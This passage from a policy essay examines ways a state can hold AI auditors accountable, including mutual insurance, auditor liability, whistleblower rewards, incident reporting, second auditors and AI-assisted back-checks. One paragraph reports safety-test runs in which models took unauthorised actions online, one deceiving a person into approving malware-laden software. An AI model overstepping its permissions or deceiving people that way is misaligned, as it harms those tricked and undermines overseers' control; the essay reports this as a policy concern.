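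Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and bars "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure and so provide no outside check. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that several developers own together, which would make each developer bear part of the others' losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar effect from a law that would make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes.

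A mutual may be the most promising kind of insurance for a state with few experts, because the developers already employ people who can judge a rival's safety work. It is also risky, because the developers would share an interest in keeping standards modest and embarrassing incidents quiet. The state would need access to the mutual's inspection records and enough expertise to understand them.

Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise money for large losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors would put up the money in advance, earn a regular payment from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. This removes the doubt about whether an insurer could pay. But an investor who owned a small share of many bonds would have little reason to inspect any one developer.

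### Suing the auditor

If the law allowed it, people harmed by an AI system could sue the auditor that passed it. A court could order the auditor to hand over its files, and the victims' lawyers would hire experts to look for mistakes in them. The state would get something like a back-check for little more than the cost of the court. However, nobody sues over a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so lawsuits would miss unsafe systems that had avoided causing harm only by luck.

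Lawsuits are also slow, as the PIP case showed. In January 2024, the drug company Merck settled with its insurers over about $1.4 billion in losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, more than six years after the attack and a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Merck was suing over insurance cover rather than a bad audit, but a case about an AI audit would probably be at least as technical.

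If an auditor again values money 20% less for each year of delay, a 50% chance of a penalty in seven years deters it about as much as a 10% chance of paying the same amount today. Settlements can weaken deterrence further if they keep the lawyers' findings secret, because the state then can't use those findings to remove the auditor's licence.

Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of lawsuits would make auditors refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They suggest protecting auditors who follow best practice, as long as this doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue. A court would then need an accepted standard of good auditing, which the state or an oversight board would have to set.

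### Whistleblowers

Employees of a developer or an auditor may know about a miss long before it hurts anyone. California already protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and AB 1405 will protect those at auditing firms. But protection doesn't make up for a damaged career, so a state could also offer rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The highest fine in the Illinois act is $3 million, so a reward at the same rates would be at most $900,000, which might not persuade an engineer with valuable stock in the company to report a miss.

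Whistleblower rewards are a kind of bounty, but they avoid the main weakness of paying auditors by bounty. A whistleblower usually comes across the information while doing another job, so the reward doesn't have to cover the cost of searching for it.

Whistleblowers also make it harder for a developer to buy an auditor's silence, because the developer would also have to silence everyone else who knows. If ten people know that an auditor hid a finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

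They are much less useful when an auditor misses a danger by honest mistake. If the auditor never tested for the danger and the developer didn't know about it either, nobody has any hidden information to reveal.

### An agency that can check one audit in ten

Whistleblowers could have a large effect on the cost of a revocable payment. In an invented example, an agency can back-check only one audit in ten, chosen at random. It finds and acts on every miss in the audits it checks, so back-checks alone give a discovery rate of 0.10. Whistleblowers independently reveal three misses in ten, and the agency acts on those too.

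A miss now stays hidden only if both sources fail to reveal it. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, so the combined discovery rate is 0.37. If careless auditors catch nobody and the state makes no mistakes, the payment must exceed the profit gap divided by the discovery rate. The table uses a profit gap of $500,000.

| Source of discovery | Discovery rate | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|
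| Back-checks only | 0.10 | $5 million |
| Whistleblowers only | 0.30 | $1.67 million |
| Both | 0.37 | $1.35 million |

For ten developers, whistleblowers reduce the minimum bill from $50 million to $13.5 million.

Whistleblowers also create work for the agency. Suppose ten out of 100 audits are misses. Whistleblowers reveal three, but the agency also receives four false reports for every true one. It has to investigate 15 reports and do its ten back-checks, which makes 25 cases. To reach the same discovery rate without whistleblowers, it would have to back-check 37 audits. With eight false reports for every true one, it would have 37 cases with or without whistleblowers. Investigating a report should still be easier than doing a full back-check, because the whistleblower tells the agency where to look.

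If the agency believed some of the false reports and wrongly took the payment from 5% of good auditors, the minimum payment would rise to about $1.56 million, still far below $5 million.

Random back-checks are worth keeping, even for a busy agency, because they deter the auditors that whistleblowers are least likely to expose. If the agency only followed up reports, the minimum payment would rise to just $1.67 million on average, but an auditor that trusted its staff to keep quiet would not expect to be caught.

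Nobody has measured what share of AI auditors' misses whistleblowers would reveal, and three in ten may well be too optimistic. If whistleblowers revealed only one in ten, the combined rate would be 0.19 and the payment would have to exceed about $2.6 million, roughly half what the agency would need on its own.

### Incident reports

When an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, a report can lead the state back to an audit that should have found the problem. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system through which anyone could report harm from an algorithm. They cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections, so complaints can help a small agency decide where to look. But some people complain less than others. Residents of poorer neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets.

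CSIS recommends a voluntary system and a compulsory one. The voluntary system would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it because it removes their names from reports and gives them some protection from punishment.

That bargain would limit its use for checking AI auditors, because the state can't tell which auditor missed a problem if the report doesn't identify the developer. Anonymous reports could still show which dangers auditors often overlook, so the agency could focus its back-checks on those. To penalise an auditor, the state would need compulsory reports that name the developer, such as those Illinois requires within 72 hours. But a developer won't report an incident that it doesn't notice or decides is outside the legal definition.

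Outside researchers often find flaws in AI systems but have trouble reporting them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many researchers did not know that some of the systems existed, and organisations that received reports rarely passed them on to others.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several organisations. An audit regulator could ask to be one of the recipients, which would let it learn with little effort about flaws that auditors may have missed. The regulator would still need staff to work out whether a competent auditor should have found each flaw.

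### Published reports and second auditors

Publishing audit reports lets outsiders look for mistakes at no cost to the state. Manheim and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes its inspection results for drug makers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI developers publish a standard summary of each audit, including anything the auditor could not examine, and that the auditor confirm the summary is fair. They also want donors, investors and insurers to pay independent watchdogs to assess the quality of audits.

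Outsiders can easily spot a test that an auditor left out, but without access to the evidence they can't easily tell when a test was done badly. Companies can also use a good result to distract from other problems. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups while facing legal action over how it had collected people's photos.

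A second auditor with the same access can test what outsiders can't. If two auditors each catch 60% of unsafe developers and their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 16%. The state doesn't have to repeat any tests itself and can concentrate on the cases where the auditors disagree, though it needs people who can decide which auditor is right.

Auditors who use the same methods will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. The second auditor may also be lenient with the first, as the big accounting firms seem to have been when they reviewed one another before 2002. The state could reduce this risk by choosing the second auditor itself and not telling it the first auditor's conclusions. If the state can't afford two audits of every developer, it could order a second audit for a random sample of them.

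### AI tools for a small agency

AI could let a few officials repeat many more tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where possible, which would also make them easier to rerun. They mention an early tool that checks whether a developer has changed a model since an audit. It works through the same interface that customers use, so an agency could run it without the developer's help.

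Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI tools are most reliable when people can easily check the results. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. An expert can confirm such a flaw by showing that it can be exploited. Judgements about deception are harder to check, as METR found when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

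AI tools can also misbehave during tests. In August, according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that contained hidden malware. An agency that used such models on a developer's systems would have to supervise them closely, and it might have to rent its best tools from the companies it oversees.

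An unreliable tool could still be useful if people checked the audits it flagged. Suppose an agency that could back-check ten audits in 100 by hand now uses AI to repeat the tests from 50. The tool detects 60% of the misses in those 50, which raises the discovery rate from 0.10 to 0.30. It also wrongly flags 10% of the good audits it examines. If the agency acted on every flag without checking it, it would punish 5% of all good auditors by mistake, and the payment would have to exceed four times the profit gap.

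If ten of the 100 audits were misses, the tool would flag only seven or eight audits. The agency's staff could investigate all of these instead of doing their ten back-checks. If they cleared every good auditor the tool had flagged, the minimum payment would fall from ten times the gap to about 3.3 times. This result requires staff who can recognise when the tool is wrong. It also requires that auditors haven't used the same tool, since it would probably miss the same dangers twice.
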